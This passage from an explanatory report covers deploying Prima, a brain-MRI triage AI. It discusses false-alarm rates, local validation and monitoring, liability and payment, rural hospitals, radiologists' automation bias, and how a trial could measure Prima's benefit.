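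The version of Prima that uses the patient's clinical history is harder to install than the one that uses images alone. According to the paper's methods, that history came from the radiology report, which doesn't exist yet when a new scan enters the queue. A hospital would have to take the history from the doctor's order instead and check that the classifier still works. The classifier also depends on one OpenAI embedding model and would need retraining with another if OpenAI withdrew it.

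Next, the hospital has to choose a cut-off for each of the 52 diagnoses, and false alarms add up even when every cut-off is strict. At a specificity of 98% for each diagnosis, the average that Aidoc reports, a patient with none of the conditions would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. Reducing that chance to 10% would require a specificity of about 99.8% for each. Real errors tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true chance would be lower than 65%, but a hospital would still be better off turning off most of the alarms. Prima's single urgency score avoids the problem if the hospital uses it only to set the order in which scans are read.

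### Local checks and monitoring

A hospital should then run Prima silently on its own patients and compare the scores with the final reports. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint surgery, puts this step between technical validation and supervised use. The step is meant to find problems that arise from the hospital's own scanners, patients and working habits before they can hurt anyone.

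The time needed to collect 50 urgent cases depends heavily on the hospital's size. If one scan in ten is urgent, Michigan would need about a week, while a hospital that does five brain MRIs a day would need 100 days. Fifty cases would still be too few to show whether Prima works equally well for strokes, bleeds and infections.

Performance can also change later, for instance after a scanner upgrade or a new protocol. The simplest warning sign is a sudden change in the share of scans that Prima flags. A hospital can also compare the flags with radiologists' reports, but this check becomes less reliable once radiologists can see the flags, because they may repeat Prima's mistakes in their reports. Having someone read a random sample of scans without seeing Prima's output would avoid this problem. The arthroplasty review recommends deciding in advance what drop in performance would make the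 hospital retrain, restrict or withdraw a tool. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) adds that each step towards clinical use should have a named clinical and technical owner.

### Liability and payment

The radiologist who signs the report remains responsible for it, whatever the software suggested. Responsibility for a delay before anyone opens the scan is less clear. If Prima wrongly put a scan showing a bleed at the bottom of the reading list, the radiologist might have done nothing wrong, and the patient's lawyers would pursue the hospital or the software's supplier. A hospital that had downloaded Prima itself would have little recourse against a supplier, because the standard MIT licence provides software "as is" and disclaims liability.

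Bressman and colleagues propose shifting liability toward the developer as AI gains independence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk tasks that the AI performs with some autonomy, according to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*. Ranking a worklist doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the software acts before a doctor has checked its output but a mistake can be very dangerous.

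Payment is another obstacle. Mahajan and Powell (2025) argue in the abstract of *Generalist medical AI reimbursement challenges and opportunities* that the value of AI that does several tasks at once is hard to capture in current payment systems. They consider tiered payments and payments linked to value. Prima's triage role is especially hard to bill for because it produces no extra scan or report. A hospital might save money through shorter stays or faster reading, but nobody has measured either for Prima.

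### What a small rural hospital would need

Gulani, Michigan's radiology chair, argues that large health systems with growing volumes and rural hospitals with few resources both need new technology "to improve access to radiology services" (quoted in Fromson).

A hospital could run Prima on one GPU. A secure connection to its scan archive, someone to maintain the software, and enough staff time to check the results on local patients would be harder to arrange. The hospital would still need a radiologist to write and sign the reports.

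Many small hospitals send their scans to a radiology group elsewhere. Prima would be more useful to the group, which has scans from many hospitals in one queue. The group could spread the cost of the software across those hospitals and collect cases for local checks much faster. A hospital that does only five brain MRIs a day has hardly any queue to reorder. A flag could still prompt someone there to phone the remote radiologist, but a patient with a bleed might then need a transfer to a hospital with a neurosurgeon, and reading the scan sooner won't help much if no bed or ambulance is available.

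### Radiologists working with an AI co-pilot

Hollon wants Prima to be a "co-pilot", so its value depends on the radiologist as well as the model. Evidence from hospitals is mixed. Radiologists became less accurate at detecting bleeds when they used AI in a study in Alabama, but not in one in Seoul.

One danger is automation bias, doctors' tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes this tendency as well documented. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 92 of 100 bleeds. An AI flags 85 of them, and the radiologist confirms 98% of those, or about 83. To match the unaided result, the radiologist must still find about nine of the 15 that the AI missed. If the lack of a flag makes the radiologist less careful and they find only six of those 15, the total falls to 89, three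 fewer than without the AI, even though the AI was right about most patients.

One remedy from medical training is to have doctors commit to their own interpretation before they see the AI's. This works for a list of diagnoses, which the software can hide until the radiologist has finished, but less well for triage, because a scan's place in the queue already reveals the AI's conclusion. A radiologist who reaches the bottom of a list sorted by Prima knows the remaining scans are supposed to be normal.

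A hospital could measure Prima's effect on trainees before using it clinically. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* proposes that trainees read held-out cases with and without AI while supervisors record when the trainees accept, change or reject its suggestions. The cases Prima got wrong would be the most informative.

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* reports that Hollon's lab is studying clinicians working with its newest model, Neuro-VL, and plans a prospective evaluation. The lab agrees with those who want trials before routine use, writing that only rigorous prospective studies can establish whether Neuro-VL leads to better decisions, faster work or better outcomes.

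### A trial that could settle Prima's benefit

The most useful trial would test Prima as a triage tool in several health systems that are outside Michigan and have long MRI queues. The team would freeze the software and its cut-offs before enrolling the first patient. Radiologists would read every scan as usual, except that Prima would set the order.

LungIMPACT, the English chest X-ray trial, switched reordering on and off by the day. Daily switching would work badly where scans wait more than two days on average, because patients from a day with the usual order would still be in the queue when reordering began. A stepped-wedge design, one of the options in *Clinical Harness*, would avoid most of this overlap. Every hospital would start with its usual order and switch to Prima's on a randomly assigned date. The analysis would have to allow for changes over time, such as the arrival of new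 radiologists.

Some hospitals could also try a simpler rule that uses only the reason for the scan and the date of the next appointment. If the rule worked as well as Prima, they wouldn't need the AI.

The main outcome should be the time from scan to treatment, or to a doctor's decision that none is needed, among patients with an urgent, unsuspected finding. These patients have the most to gain from changing the order in which scans are read. A panel unaware of that order would decide which patients belong in this group. It would review all reports with serious findings, and a random sample of the rest to catch cases the radiologist missed.

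The trial should also measure harm, including how long patients wait after Prima moves them down the list, how many urgent findings radiologists miss, and how many false alerts occur per day. Comparing the waits of rural and urban patients would be the first test of the university's claim about disparities.

Showing that Prima improves survival or recovery would take a much larger trial. Suppose 30% of patients with an unsuspected urgent finding now die or end up disabled, and Prima could reduce that to 25%. The trial would need about 1,250 such patients per group, by a standard calculation that allows a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If 1% of brain MRIs show such a finding, that means about 250,000 scans, more than Michigan performs in eight years. A stepped-wedge design would need even more, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar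 outcomes.

Ten large health systems might complete a large trial of Prima in a year or two. A smaller trial could first measure whether Prima shortens the time to treatment. If treatment started no sooner, as in the LungIMPACT trial, there would be little reason to pay for the larger trial.
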